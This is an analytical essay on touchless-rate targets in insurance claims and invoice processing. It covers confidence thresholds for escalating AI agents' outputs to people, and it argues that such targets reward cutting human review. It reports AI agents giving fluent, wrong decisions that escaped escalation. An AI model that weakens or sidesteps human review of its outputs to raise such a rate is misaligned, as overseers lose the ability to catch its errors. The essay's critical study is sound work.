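# Straight-through processing and touchless-rate targets as pressure to cut human review

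## What a touchless rate measures and how an escalation threshold sets it

Straight-through processing is the handling of a case, such as an insurance claim, a supplier's invoice, a payment or a refund request, from receipt to final outcome with no human action on it. Organisations that automate such work usually measure the share of all cases handled this way, called the touchless rate, and many set a target for it. A case that nobody touches costs less and finishes sooner, but no employee has had the chance to notice a mistake in it. Companies now apply the same measure to AI agents, meaning software built on a language model that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The people who run, study and regulate these systems disagree about whether the rate should be a target at all, and much of that disagreement depends on what exactly the rate measures.

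### One claim and one invoice

A clinic treats a patient for a sore throat, runs a test, and sends the patient's health insurer an electronic claim with a membership number, a diagnosis code and a code for each service. The insurer's system checks that the claim is complete, that the patient had cover on that day and that the clinic has a contract. It compares the services with the diagnosis and the policy's exclusions, looks up the agreed price, subtracts what the patient owes, and approves or refuses payment. Then it sends a statement and any money due. If no employee acted on the claim, it went straight through. Health insurers call this auto-adjudication.

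People can enter the process at several points. A clerk may have to type in a paper claim or write to the clinic about a missing code. FICO's *Claims Automation for Health Plans*, a software vendor's account, describes health plans that automatically hold some claims for manual review because the patient's condition is unusual or because of the plan's past experience with a certain procedure or diagnosis. Other claims go to a reviewer, before or after payment, because an analytic model has flagged possible fraud or waste. A claim reviewed only after payment is still a released case, because its automated outcome took effect before anyone reviewed it. A case that the rules or the model cannot settle is an exception, and sending a case to a person is escalation.

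For the invoice, IBM's *What is straight-through processing?* supplies a usable example, a grocery chain that orders ten 25-pound boxes of tomatoes. The chain's inventory system issues a purchase order. The boxes arrive and the warehouse records a receipt. When the supplier's invoice comes in, the chain's software compares three documents: what the chain ordered, what arrived, and what the supplier wants to be paid for. If they agree, the software pays. If the invoice lists ten boxes and the receipt nine, nothing in the documents settles which is right, and somebody has to ring the warehouse. (People loaded and unloaded the tomatoes in either case, but the case being counted is the invoice.)

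IBM uses "STP rate" for both the percentage of a process that runs automatically and the percentage of transactions that do. Only the second is a touchless rate, and the two can differ widely. If software performs nine of the ten steps on every invoice and a clerk performs the tenth, the process is 90% automated but the touchless rate is zero.

### From share trades to claims

Straight-through processing comes from the financial markets of the 1990s. A share trade passed through the records of several firms and settled days later, and each time somebody copied the details from one system into another, a mistake could delay settlement. Euromoney's *STP runs into the Red Queen effect* recounts how an industry coalition of custodians, brokers and investment managers made the subject a top priority around 2000, under pressure to settle American trades by the next business day. The US Securities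 and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted next-day settlement about two decades later, in a rule printed in the Federal Register (2023). It described straight-through processing as automation of the whole trade process, from execution through settlement, "without manual intervention", and cited a securities industry report of July 2000 for the term. The rule also binds the firms that electronically match the two sides of a trade. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Straight-through processing by clearing agencies that provide a central matching service*, they must keep written policies designed to facilitate straight-through processing and report to the SEC every twelve months.

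In the share-trading market, a regulator wants fewer people handling each case. Both parties to a trade already have a record of what they agreed, and the work is mostly making those records match. Deciding whether a policy covers a patient's treatment is a different kind of work. The term "straight-through processing" is now used there too, but the conditions that made it uncontroversial in share trading carried over less easily.

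The definitions also differ on whether a payment can count as straight-through if a person must approve it. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the central banks' committee on payment systems (CPMI), requires automated processing from end to end "without the need for re-keying or reformatting data". Payments Canada, which runs that country's clearing systems, specifies that "no human intervention is required". If a supervisor must click "approve" on a payment that nobody has retyped, the payment can meet a literal reading of the re-keying test but fails the Canadian one. An executive at the trade-processing firm Omgeo conceded in WatersTechnology's *Straight Through to...What?* that the term means different things to different people, although the industry had been discussing it since the 1990s.

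Insurers took up the idea later. PropertyCasualty360, a trade publication, credited better software and AI with making it workable for claims, and pointed to the start-up insurer Lemonade, which had processed one claim in three seconds. Part of the better software was robotic process automation: programs that operate other programs by fixed rules. IEEE (2017), the engineering standards body, dates this technology to about 2010 and describes it as working through the same interface that a human operator would use. Such a program opens the claims system, reads a field, types it into the accounting system and presses the button. Companies first used it for rote transactions, and it let them automate across old systems that had no other connection. (It does re-key the data, of course, only without a person.)

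Insurance regulators have not settled the vocabulary either. In December 2025, a working group of the NAIC, the association of American state insurance commissioners, discussed a tool that covers insurers' AI systems. An industry representative recommended defining "support", "augment" and "automate", and was told that the group was looking for suggestions.

### Three quantities

Three quantities are enough to describe what a system of this kind does. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, define them for AI systems whose answers go either straight out or to an expert:

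- r, the touchless rate (their "automation rate"), is the probability that the system releases a fresh case.
- b is the probability that it releases a fresh case with a wrong outcome.
- e, the released-error rate, is the share of released cases whose outcome is wrong, so that e = b / r.

Rearranging this gives b = r × e. An insurer with 10,000 claims, a touchless rate of 38% and a released-error rate of 5% sends out 190 wrong decisions, or 1.9% of all claims. If it raises r to 60% and e stays at 5%, it sends out 300. The released work is as accurate as before, but 110 more claimants receive a wrong decision that nobody reviewed.

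Whether there are more wrong decisions in total depends on the reviewers. *BatteryLake* (2026), which describes a system for curating data on battery ageing, uses the same product, r × e, as its measure of remaining error and treats human effort as proportional to 1 − r, on the stated assumption that reviewers are always right. *READY or Not* (2026), on the deployment of AI agents in companies, drops that assumption. If people settle a share a of the escalated cases correctly, the share of all cases with a wrong final outcome is

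r × e + (1 − r) × (1 − a).

Releasing more cases can therefore reduce total error, provided that people would have got those cases wrong more often than the machine does, but it can also increase total error. The formula alone does not determine which will happen, and only evidence about a can show it.

A company can read r from its system logs every day at no cost. It cannot read e there because released cases are, by definition, unchecked. To estimate e, it needs an audit sample, a random selection of released cases that people check afterwards. This uses some of the labour that automation saved.

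### The threshold

A fixed rule escalates a case when some condition fails. With a statistical model or a language model, escalation usually depends on a confidence score, a number attached to each answer that is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. Cases that score below the escalation threshold go to a person, so lowering the threshold reduces the number of cases escalated.

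Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured how this affects errors. They had a small language model answer 10,705 questions, nearly all testing reading comprehension with the answer in an accompanying passage, and trained a separate scorer to predict from the model's internal state whether each answer was right. When every answer was released, 81% were correct. They then looked for the thresholds at which the released answers would reach a given accuracy. The accuracy targets and touchless rates in the table are theirs, and the other figures are calculated by arithmetic.

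| Accuracy required of released answers | Touchless rate r | Released-error rate e | Share of all answers released wrong, b | Errors among the answers added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 38.2% | 3% | 1.1% | – |
| 95% | 62.1% | 5% | 3.1% | about 8% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 10% | 8.6% | about 23% |
| none (release everything) | 100% | 19% | 19% | about 72% |

The last column deserves more attention than it normally gets. Moving from the 95% row to the 90% row affects only an additional 23.4% of the workload, and nearly a quarter of those answers are wrong. An average over all released cases dilutes these errors with the easy answers that were already being released, so the released-error rate rises only from 5% to 10%, which may look tolerable.

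At the 95% target, 43% of the answers in the review queue were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so reviewers spent their time where errors were more common. This works only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones, and not every score does. When Alves and Vermeersch had the language model state its own confidence, it used only eight distinct values across all 10,705 answers, and no threshold on those values reached even 90% accuracy.

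A threshold that works on one kind of case may not work on another. At the same threshold of 0.5, the error rate among the scorer's released answers was 5% on familiar material and 12% on six unfamiliar sets of questions. Getting back to 5% meant releasing only 20.7% of the answers, about a third of the earlier share. The model in this experiment is tiny by 2026 standards, so these figures should not be applied to a current product. The rise in errors on unfamiliar material is harder to dismiss, because a claims department's cases also change from year to year.

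Cho and Sun prove that lowering the threshold can never reduce r but may move the released-error rate, e, in either direction. The error rate can fall if the score sorts cases badly and the newly released cases happen to be better than the average of the old ones. In systems that draft, check and redraft, the threshold can also affect e by changing which answer the customer gets, as well as whether a person sees it. Suppose the first draft of an answer scores 0.80 and the second 0.90. With the threshold at 0.85 the second draft goes out, and with the threshold at 0.75 the first one does. Nobody can therefore infer e from r, or from the scores, without checking answers.

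One can choose the threshold by starting from the largest acceptable released-error rate or from the staff available. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) takes staffing into account by including among its constraints the largest share of documents that the available reviewers can handle. A touchless target fixes r without considering either limit, and the score then determines e. The target is also incomplete as a staffing plan. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a percentage is not an operating policy until someone has also worked out how many cases people should expect to receive. A touchless rate of 95% leaves people 50 cases a week if 1,000 arrive and 5,000 if 100,000 arrive.

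### Fixed rules and an agent's judgement

A rule such as "pay if the invoice price is within 2% of the order price" gives the same result every time, and when it fails anyone can see why. But it works only if the facts are already in the right fields. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) explains that a rule engine applies known logic well once the relevant facts are available, and that a language model can help when those facts are in a business description or an underwriter's notes. The paper avoids drawing too sharp a contrast, since one system may well use both.

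For escalation, the most important difference between rules and language models is how they handle a missing fact. A rule that requires a building's age will normally stop if the field is empty, and the case becomes an exception, but a language model can fail to recognise the exception and produce a fluent decision anyway. Richardson and colleagues compared three systems on synthetic applications for small-business insurance: a lone language model, a model that looked up passages in the underwriting guide, and a multi-step agent that also checked outside data and explicitly tested for missing facts before it accepted, rejected or referred an application. The multi-step agent did best overall, with its largest gains on applications that needed several steps of reasoning or had missing information. On these, the added structure helped it avoid straight-through decisions that the facts did not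 support.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes an agent that investigated 60 possible frauds and reached the right verdict in 39 (65%). A simple cut-off on the score from an existing statistical classifier got 43 right. The agent departed from the classifier eight times, and six of those departures turned a right answer into a wrong one, often with a coherent written rationale. The researchers afterwards tested an escalation rule based mainly on clear disagreement between agent and classifier. It sent two of the 60 cases to a person, giving a touchless rate of 96.7%. If the agent's verdict stood in the other 58 cases, at least 19 of them were wrong, a released-error rate of about a third. Sixty cases are too few to say much about fraud agents in general, but they show that the touchless rate r can be nearly 100% while the released-error rate e is very high.

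### What goes into the denominator

So far r has been a share of all cases. In practice, someone has to decide which cases to include and what counts as a touch, and those decisions can change the rate more than a new model would.

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims in a month and 3,800 go from receipt to outcome with no human action, so the touchless rate is 38%. A manager then argues that 3,000 of the claims are "complex", that nobody ever meant to automate them, and that they should be left out of the figure. None of those 3,000 went through untouched, so the rate becomes 3,800 out of 7,000, or 54%. On 800 of the remaining claims, the only human action was a supervisor clicking "approve". If the insurer treats that click as a formality and stops counting it, the rate becomes 4,600 out of 7,000, or 66%. The rate has risen from 38% to 66% with no change in how anyone handled the claims.

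Neither step is dishonest in itself. The 54% measures how well the automation does on the claims it was built for, which is a reasonable thing to measure. The click is harder to judge, because the supervisor may have clicked by reflex or read the claim first, and the log will probably look the same either way. The problem is comparing a figure calculated on one basis with a target, or another company's benchmark, calculated on another. Excluding complex claims also creates an obvious temptation to classify more claims as complex.

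*Claims Auto-Adjudication Rate* (2017), from OpsDog, a firm that sells benchmarking data, has a stricter formula than many internal dashboards would need. The denominator is every claim adjudicated, manually or automatically, which would give the invented insurer its 38%. The numerator includes automatic refusals as well as automatic approvals, so an insurer could raise the rate equally by paying more claims untouched or by refusing more of them untouched. The numerator also excludes any claim that turns out to contain an error needing manual repair. If 200 of the 3,800 came back in this way, the rate would fall to 36%. This correction is sound, but it removes only the errors that are found, so an insurer that looked less hard for mistakes would report a higher rate.

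### The same measure for AI agents

In customer service the nearest equivalent is the resolution rate, the share of conversations counted as settled by an AI agent without a human colleague. A customer who got a refund and one who gave up and closed the window may look alike in the data unless someone asks them or checks whether they came back the next day. A resolution rate therefore resembles r but includes an unverified belief about e. For agents in general, *READY or Not* defines autonomous coverage as the complement of the human-review rate and measures the success of work accepted without review separately.

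For agents that write code or operate a computer, companies may count the share of actions approved automatically instead of the share of cases. If 99% of an agent's actions are approved automatically and a task takes 100 actions, only about 37% of tasks finish without a person stepping in (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, treating the actions as independent). The share of actions also counts reading a file the same as deleting one, so an agent that reads a great many files will have a high rate whether or not a person reviews its deletions.

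## The case for raising the touchless rate

When an order, delivery record and invoice all agree, a clerk who checks them again has nothing to decide. Supporters of a higher touchless rate argue that much of the work in a claims or invoice department is like this, and that having a person handle it adds delay, expense and occasional mistakes. They also think a target is useful because a department that has to raise its rate must find out why cases stop for manual review, and the reason is often a problem with the paperwork.

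### What a person adds to a routine case

*AP in 2026* (Bartolini, 2026) reports a survey of 194 people who work in or near accounts payable, the department that pays a company's suppliers. Their most common complaints, at 48% each, were that approvals take too long and that too many invoices become exceptions. The average invoice took 11.6 days and cost $9.90 to process. That sum pays for well under an hour of a clerk's time, so the invoice must have spent nearly all of the 11.6 days waiting in a queue.

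In older figures from American health insurance, a claim decided automatically cost 99 cents, while a delayed claim, which often needed manual work, cost $3.99. The trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive reported these figures from America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP), the insurers' own association. Automating one more claim would probably save an insurer less than the three-dollar difference, because the claims that reach people are harder on average. But AHIP's survey covered more than 453 million claims, and at that scale even a fraction of three dollars per claim is a lot of money.

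Supporters expect software to make fewer errors than a clerk on simple cases, because people mistype, get tired and overlook things. This is plausible for a job like comparing two prices, but much less so for the cases just below an escalation threshold, which would be the next to skip human review under a higher target.

A higher touchless rate can also give reviewers more time for the claims that need judgement, an argument that deserves more weight than it usually gets. For example, an insurer with 10,000 claims a month and 1,000 hours of reviewers' time can give each claim six minutes if people review them all. If 79% of claims go straight through, the remaining 2,100 can have almost 29 minutes each. But if the insurer then dismisses four-fifths of its reviewers, the hard claims go back to about six minutes each. Anyone who defends a high touchless rate on grounds of both cost and care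 therefore has to explain how much of the saved time will go to staff cuts and how much to reviewing hard claims.

*Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes how the British mobile operator began with a trial on two processes in 2010. One was the SIM swap, which moves a customer's phone number to a new card. By April 2015, O2 had more than 160 software robots, which together completed between 400,000 and 500,000 transactions a month. An employee would probably contribute little by copying that many sets of details from one screen to another. But a SIM swap can need judgement even though it is simple to carry out, because fraudsters are known to use false requests to steal phone numbers, which can do serious harm.

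Supporters apply the same reasoning to AI agents. Anthropic, which sells AI agents, has found that users give them less autonomy than the agents could handle. If that is right, some current checking is wasted.

### Health claims and cleaner inputs

American health insurers have the longest record of a rising touchless rate. According to AHIP, they auto-adjudicated 37% of claims in 2002, 75% in 2009 and 79% in 2011, so the share that needed a person fell from 63% to 21% in nine years. These figures are historical and don't show the industry's current rate.

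An insurer can raise its touchless rate, r, in two ways. It can relax its checks, so that claims that used to stop now pass, or it can get claims to arrive in better condition, so that more of them pass the same checks. Either can raise r by the same amount, but only the first reduces scrutiny. The argument that a target makes an organisation repair its inputs depends on the second.

There is some evidence that the touchless rate rose from 2009 to 2011 because more claims arrived electronically, not because insurers relaxed their checks. The electronic share of claims rose from 82% to 94% over those two years. If we assume for simplicity that insurers never auto-adjudicated paper claims, they automatically decided 91% of electronic claims in 2009 (75 of every 82) and 84% in 2011 (79 of every 94). On this assumption, the growth in electronic claims explains the whole increase in the touchless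 rate, and each electronic claim became a little less likely to go straight through. If insurers had been relaxing their checks, that likelihood would normally have risen.

The assumption is not quite true, because an insurer can scan a paper claim and process it automatically. The clinics that switched late may also have sent more difficult claims, which would lower the 84% without any change in the checks. The calculation is therefore only suggestive, and it covers just the last four points of the rise. It can't be repeated for the 38 points between 2002 and 2009, because the magazine gives no starting figure for electronic submission.

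### What the insurers' error figures add

A rising touchless rate would be bad news if the decisions were poor. During part of this period, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, published a yearly *National Health Insurer Report Card*, which put the error rate in commercial insurers' claims processing at 19.3% in 2011, 9.5% in 2012 and 7.1% in 2013. Insurers pay the AMA's members, so the AMA has an interest in finding mistakes, just as AHIP has an interest in reporting efficiency.

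In 2011, insurers automated about four-fifths of their claims and the error rate was 19.3%, but that is not a released-error rate because it does not separate the claims that software decided from those that people decided. Suppose both figures described the same 100 claims, which they did not. Software decided 79, people handled 21, and about 19 were wrong. The released-error rate would be zero if all 19 errors were among the claims that people handled, and 24% if all were among the automated claims. The two series are compatible with either rate or anything in between.

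The later years somewhat support the case for a higher touchless rate, though they fall well short of showing that automation reduced errors. The AMA's error rate fell by nearly two-thirds between 2011 and 2013. AHIP's series, as the magazine reports it, stops at 2011, so this fall can't be compared with any change in the touchless rate. But unless insurers abandoned automation on a large scale in 2012, which would have been surprising after a decade of growth, they cut their errors while software was still deciding most claims. A high touchless rate therefore did not make an error rate near 20% unavoidable.

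Measured error rates depend heavily on how an error is defined. The practice-management company athenahealth, which tracks payments to doctors, found that major insurers resolved 95.5% of claims on the first pass in 2011. This is consistent with a 19.3% error rate for that year, because an insurer can settle a claim on the first pass and still pay the wrong amount.

### Invoices and purchase orders

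Newer figures on invoices from Ardent Partners, the research firm that Bartolini founded, allow a better test of the argument about inputs. *The State of ePayables 2025* compares a "Best-in-Class" group with all the other companies in a survey of 204 professionals (Bartolini, 2025). The same comparison for 2023, now dated, appears in *Smarter strategy and clearer vision*, a summary of Ardent's findings by the software vendor Corcentric. The 2026 survey gives only averages. Bottomline, a payments company, sponsored the 2025 and 2026 reports.

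| | 2023, best group | 2023, others | 2025, best group | 2025, others | 2025, average | 2026, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touchless rate | 48.9% | 22.7% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 35.4% | 38.3% |
| Invoices that become exceptions | 11.2% | 27.4% | 11.1% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 19.9% |
| Invoices linked to a purchase order | 83.7% | 47.7% | 84.0% | 47.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Suppliers that invoice electronically | 58.4% | 39.6% | 67.2% | 47.3% | 57.4% | 45.7% |
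| Cost per invoice | $2.81 | $13.70 | $2.65 | $12.42 | $9.84 | $9.90 |
| Days per invoice | 3.4 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 | 11.6 |

Vendors like this comparison because the best group has nearly twice the touchless rate and about a fifth of the cost, but it cannot show that a high touchless rate causes good results. Ardent defines the best group as the 20% of companies with the lowest processing costs and the shortest processing times. Invoices that nobody touches are cheap and quick to process, so companies with many of them tend to qualify. Companies whose invoices were simple to begin with also tend to qualify, and it doesn't follow that companies with more complex invoices should aim for the same touchless rate.

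The table also has no row for invoices that a company paid wrongly. The exception rate is the closest measure, but it is ambiguous. It falls when suppliers send better invoices, but also when a department raises the overcharge it accepts without review from 2% of the order price to 10%. In the second case, the touchless rate rises, cost and time fall, and the department moves towards the best group while paying more bills that it should have questioned.

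Purchase-order coverage is more informative because it measures how many invoices the software can compare with an order. Without an order, somebody usually has to say whether the company wanted the goods. If only invoices with a purchase order can go straight through, the other companies released about 48% of eligible invoices in 2023 (22.7 out of every 47.7). Had they kept that proportion but raised their purchase-order coverage to the best group's 83.7%, their touchless rate would have been about 40%. Better coverage alone would therefore have closed roughly two-thirds of the gap, without loosening any check.

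The same calculation on the 2025 figures attributes the entire gap to purchase-order coverage, but one of those figures may be a misprint. The report gives 47.3% for the other companies in two adjacent rows, one of which is purchase-order coverage. If one-fifth of companies had 84.0% coverage and the rest had 47.3%, the average would be about 55%, well below the published 65.4%. If the published average is correct, the others' coverage was nearer 61%, and purchase orders explain about half of the gap. The 2025 data therefore support only an estimate between half and all of it. Even that range is rough, because some invoices without an order, such as those for monthly rent, can also go through untouched.

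The reason for the rest is less clear. More of the best group's suppliers invoice electronically, which removes typing errors. In the best group, 71% of companies can also match an invoice against an order or a delivery record, compared with 61% of the others. This doesn't suggest that the leading companies check less, although a department with matching software can still set wide tolerances.

The 2026 averages fit poorly with the argument that every rise in the touchless rate comes from cleaner inputs. The rate rose by about three points, but purchase-order coverage did not change, the share of suppliers invoicing electronically fell from 57.4% to 45.7%, and exceptions became more frequent. Ardent surveyed a different set of people each year, and the fall in electronic suppliers looks more like a change in the sample than a real decline. Even so, this rise can't be used as evidence for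 the argument.

Good inputs generally seem to raise the touchless rate, but there is little evidence on whether setting a target for the rate leads companies to improve their inputs. In the 2026 survey, 44% of departments set performance targets of some kind at the start of the year, but Bartolini does not compare their inputs with those of other departments. Companies also have other reasons to improve their inputs. Bartolini noted in 2025 that a growing number of governments, particularly in Europe and Latin America, require electronic invoices by law.

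A sceptical finance director might also ask why the company should target the touchless rate. If purchase orders are the main reason invoices go through untouched, the company could set a target for purchase-order coverage instead and let the touchless rate follow. Nobody can meet that target by widening a tolerance. Supporters can reasonably reply that a company seldom knows in advance what is stopping its cases. This month it may be missing orders, and next month a supplier's new invoice layout. A target for the overall rate gives the department a reason to look for whichever obstacle is largest. However, every way of removing an obstacle counts towards that target, including removing a useful check.

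### Lemonade

Lemonade, the insurer with the three-second claim, publishes more figures of this kind than most. According to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it filed in February 2026, the company was automating roughly 55% of its claims from start to finish at the end of 2025, with instant or near-instant processing. Its claims software takes the customer's first report without human help 96% of the time. If the software has no authority to settle a claim, or the claim raises a concern, it passes the claim to an employee chosen by speciality and workload.

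A company built around AI has a lower touchless rate than health insurers had in 2011, most likely because its claims arrive in a less standard form. A clinic sends a health insurer a claim already divided into standard codes, whereas a customer with a burst pipe sends a description of what happened and perhaps some photographs. Touchless rates from different lines of insurance are hardly comparable, so there is little reason to use one line's target for another.

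The savings are considerable. Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the cost of handling claims fell to a record low of 5% of earned premiums, from 13% in the third quarter of 2022, and puts the industry average at about 9%. The ratio had reached 7% by the third quarter of 2025, while the number of claims grew more than two and a half times, according to Insurance Business' *Lemonade reports record Q3 growth and path toward profitability* (2025). This ratio can also fall because customers pay more, and Lemonade's average premium per customer rose 8% in the year to June 2026. The cost of handling a single claim doesn't depend on premiums, and Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* reports that it fell from $44 in 2021 to $14 in 2025 for pet claims.

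It is unclear how much of this comes from claims that nobody touches. Lemonade credits higher rates of instant settlement in pet and renters' insurance, but also AI tools that help its employees with the claims they still handle. Car insurance also reached a record low, which Lemonade attributes to earlier notice of accidents, often through crash detection in its app, and to better sorting of claims. An insurer could make those gains and still have a person handle every car claim. Between late 2022 and the end of 2025, Lemonade added 1.2 million customers while its headcount fell by 6%. That figure covers the whole company, not just the claims department, but it suggests that much of the saved labour went into growth without new staff, and perhaps less into spending longer on difficult claims.

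Claims can be cheap to handle and still be decided badly. One risk that Lemonade lists for investors is that its algorithms may lead it to overpay claims. Serious overpayment should raise the gross loss ratio, which is the cost of claims and of handling them as a share of premiums, but the ratio fell from 73% in 2024 to 64% in 2025. This is only weak evidence against overpayment, because the ratio also depends on prices and the weather, and wrongful refusals would lower it too. *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money* (Cueto, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the ratio was rising again, but for the same reasons this does not show that the software was at fault. An audit sample of the automated claims, with refusals and payments counted separately, would be a much better guide to their accuracy than changes in the loss ratio.

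## The case that a touchless target rewards cutting review

Critics of touchless targets object that fixing the work and no longer checking it count equally toward the target, even though no longer checking is usually much easier. They can still accept nearly everything that supporters say about routine cases.

### Ways to raise the rate

| Change | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner inputs | A supplier starts to bill in the same units as the order | Improves the work: more cases pass the same checks |
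| A better model | New software reads blurred scans correctly | Improves the work: more cases deserve a high score |
| A lower escalation threshold | Answers that score 0.85 go out, where 0.95 used to be the minimum | Reduces checking |
| Wider tolerances | The software pays invoices up to 10% above the order price instead of 2% | Reduces checking |
| Bulk approval | A supervisor approves 200 cases with one click, and nobody counts the click | Reduces checking |
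| A human who is hard to reach | The option to speak to an employee moves three menus down | Reduces checking |
| A redefined touch | The department stops counting corrections made at a later step | Changes only the figure |

Tungsten Automation's help page for its invoice software, *Improve processing efficiency*, describes several ways to raise the touchless rate. It recommends clearer scans, a more accurate extraction engine and supplier records that match what appears on the invoice, all of which improve the work. It also explains a setting for manual verification. With "Always", people verify every document and the rate is 0%. With "On field error", they see only the documents in which the software flags a value as uncertain, and a company with good inputs can still reach 100%. With "Never", the rate is 100% whatever the quality of the documents. A department that has kept its checks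 can therefore report the same 100% rate as a department that has none.

Redefining a touch can be just as simple. In the same software, an employee who assigns an invoice to an account during verification has touched it, but the rate does not cover the later approval step. Tungsten Automation suggests moving the task to approval, where software can do some of it. If an employee still does it by hand, the rate rises without saving any work.

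Reducing checks is sometimes reasonable. Paying a clerk to query a 40-cent difference makes no sense, and Tungsten Automation mentions customers who choose "Never" because their invoices arrive as structured data, which leaves little to misread. But if a new model produces higher confidence scores than the old one without being more accurate, keeping the same threshold has the same effect as lowering it.

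### Why cutting review is quicker

Medius, which also sells invoice software, tells customers about Diana, the accounts-payable manager at a large cosmetics brand. The brand's biggest supplier of essential oils sometimes bills by weight and sometimes by the bottle, so its invoices don't match the orders. Diana works out how much time staff spend matching such invoices by hand and takes the figures to procurement. They agree to approach the three suppliers that cause most of the trouble. If that fails, procurement will confirm the order details every time.

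The same page explains how to widen the tolerances instead, and estimates that configuring them takes "Less than a minute". Medius does advise customers to weigh automation against the loss of control, and to look for a cause when one supplier keeps failing. Stampli's *Finance Index* says more bluntly that persistent price mismatches mean the order data are out of date, and that the company should correct the data rather than keep widening the tolerance. But Diana's remedy needs the cooperation of another department and three other companies, and a manager with a target to meet by December may not get it in time.

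Lowering a threshold is similarly easy. Rossum, whose software reads business documents, set a default confidence threshold of 0.975 in a feature it has since marked as deprecated, and warned that this would allow "very little, if any, automation". Customers could change the default in a few clicks. Another of Rossum's help pages lists a low score among the "automation blockers" and explains where to lower the threshold for the field concerned. Calling a low score a blocker presents it as an obstacle, even though the threshold is meant to stop doubtful values.

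Lowering a threshold also has a more certain result. Cho and Sun proved that it can never reduce the touchless rate, whereas a supplier may ignore a request to change its invoices. The labour saving appears in this month's figures, while any extra errors appear later, if at all, and often in another department's budget.

New software may add to the temptation to cut review. *Why Benchmark Your AP Performance?* (Scheer, 2026), a presentation for the accounts-payable training body IOFM, gives a rough benchmark in which exceptions rise from 8% of invoices before automation to 12–18% afterwards. This is partly because software catches mismatches that clerks overlooked and applies a strict tolerance where a clerk would have judged an invoice close enough. A manager who has just promised savings from the software may then find that it stops more invoices than expected, and the obvious remedy is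 to widen the tolerances.

All this establishes opportunity and motive. Help pages and benchmarks can't show how many managers actually take the shortcut.

### Kerr and Goodhart

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the general problem in a 1975 essay, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his cases was the health claims division of an American insurer. The firm wanted accurate payments and judged accuracy by returned cheques and letters of complaint. Overpaid policyholders generally kept quiet, so these measures mostly caught underpayments. The firm also measured how many claims it paid within two days, and writing to a doctor to clear up an ambiguous bill would hurt that figure. New employees soon learned to pay when in doubt.

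Kerr concluded that organisations should align their rewards with the behaviour they want. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises later writers for narrowing this advice to incentive pay and neglecting the other ways companies influence behaviour. That criticism applies to both sides here. A touchless target can put pressure on a manager through next year's staffing budget even if no bonus depends on it. A manager whose bonus does depend on it may still refuse to relax a check, out of professional pride or because company rules forbid it.

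Goodhart's law, also from 1975, concerns what happens to the measure itself. *Goodhart's Law* (2018) reprints the economist Charles Goodhart's own account. Several statistical relationships involving the money supply had weakened in the 1970s, as might be expected in a decade of oil shocks and high inflation, but the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked, as a humorous aside at a conference in Sydney, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers start to rely on it for control.

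Bartolini's surveys of accounts-payable departments suggest that companies with high touchless rates tend to have cleaner inputs. If finance directors see those surveys and demand a higher rate, some managers may respond by widening tolerances. A high rate would then be weaker evidence of clean inputs than it was when the surveys were taken. Goodhart's remark does not explain why managers would respond that way or how strongly, so a model of the manager's choice is also needed.

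### A manager with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models jobs in which the employer can measure one task but not another. One example is teaching, where test scores measure pupils' basic skills but not their curiosity. The core of the model also fits a claims manager if a few terms are relabeled.

Let m be the attention that the manager gives to raising the touchless rate and u the attention given to catching wrong outcomes. The employer observes only a noisy signal of the first, x = m + ε, where ε is random with an average of zero. Pay is αx + β, so β is the salary and α the strength of the bonus. The manager's effort has a personal cost C(m + u), which depends only on the total. On average the manager therefore ends up with

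αm + β − C(m + u),

less an allowance for risk that does not depend on m or u. Now move one hour from u to m. The total is the same, so the cost is the same, but pay rises by α. The manager gains from every such move until u is zero, and this is true of any positive α, however small.

Without a bonus (α = 0), the manager has no financial reason to prefer either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, and that they will divide it as the employer asks. Under these assumptions, a fixed salary is better than any bonus if the employer gets no benefit unless someone attends to the unmeasured task. They prove this for a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail.

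Care drops all the way to zero because the model treats the two tasks as perfect substitutes. In a more general version, the best bonus rate is

Vₘ − Vᵤ × (Cₘᵤ / Cᵤᵤ),

divided by a positive number that grows with the noise in the measure and the manager's dislike of risk. Vₘ and Vᵤ are the values to the employer of a little more of each kind of attention. Cᵤᵤ is how quickly extra care becomes more burdensome, and Cₘᵤ is how much work on the rate adds to the burden of care. If the two compete, Cₘᵤ is positive and the bonus should be smaller, possibly even negative. If work on the rate makes care easier, Cₘᵤ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

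Much of the dispute about touchless targets depends on the sign of Cₘᵤ. Once Diana's suppliers bill in the right units, her staff have more time for suspicious invoices, so the two tasks complement each other. Supporters have that kind of improvement in mind. Critics expect managers to widen the tolerance, and the model probably understates the harm from doing so. In the model, the measured task only distracts people from the unmeasured one, whereas widening a tolerance removes the check directly.

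The model also suggests remedies short of abolishing the target. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully. They find that an employer should group easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, which here would mean making different managers responsible for the touchless rate and the checks. Restrictions can also replace incentives. Tungsten Automation's software lets a company limit which users may switch off verification for a supplier, and a company with a touchless target has good reason to deny that permission to whoever must meet the target.

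### What the average hides

A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims and sorts them into four bands by its model's confidence. Each review costs $25, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the claims they review. Each row below includes the effect of releasing every band above it.

| Confidence band | Claims | Errors in the band | Touchless rate | Released errors | Released-error rate | Break-even cost of an error |
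|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
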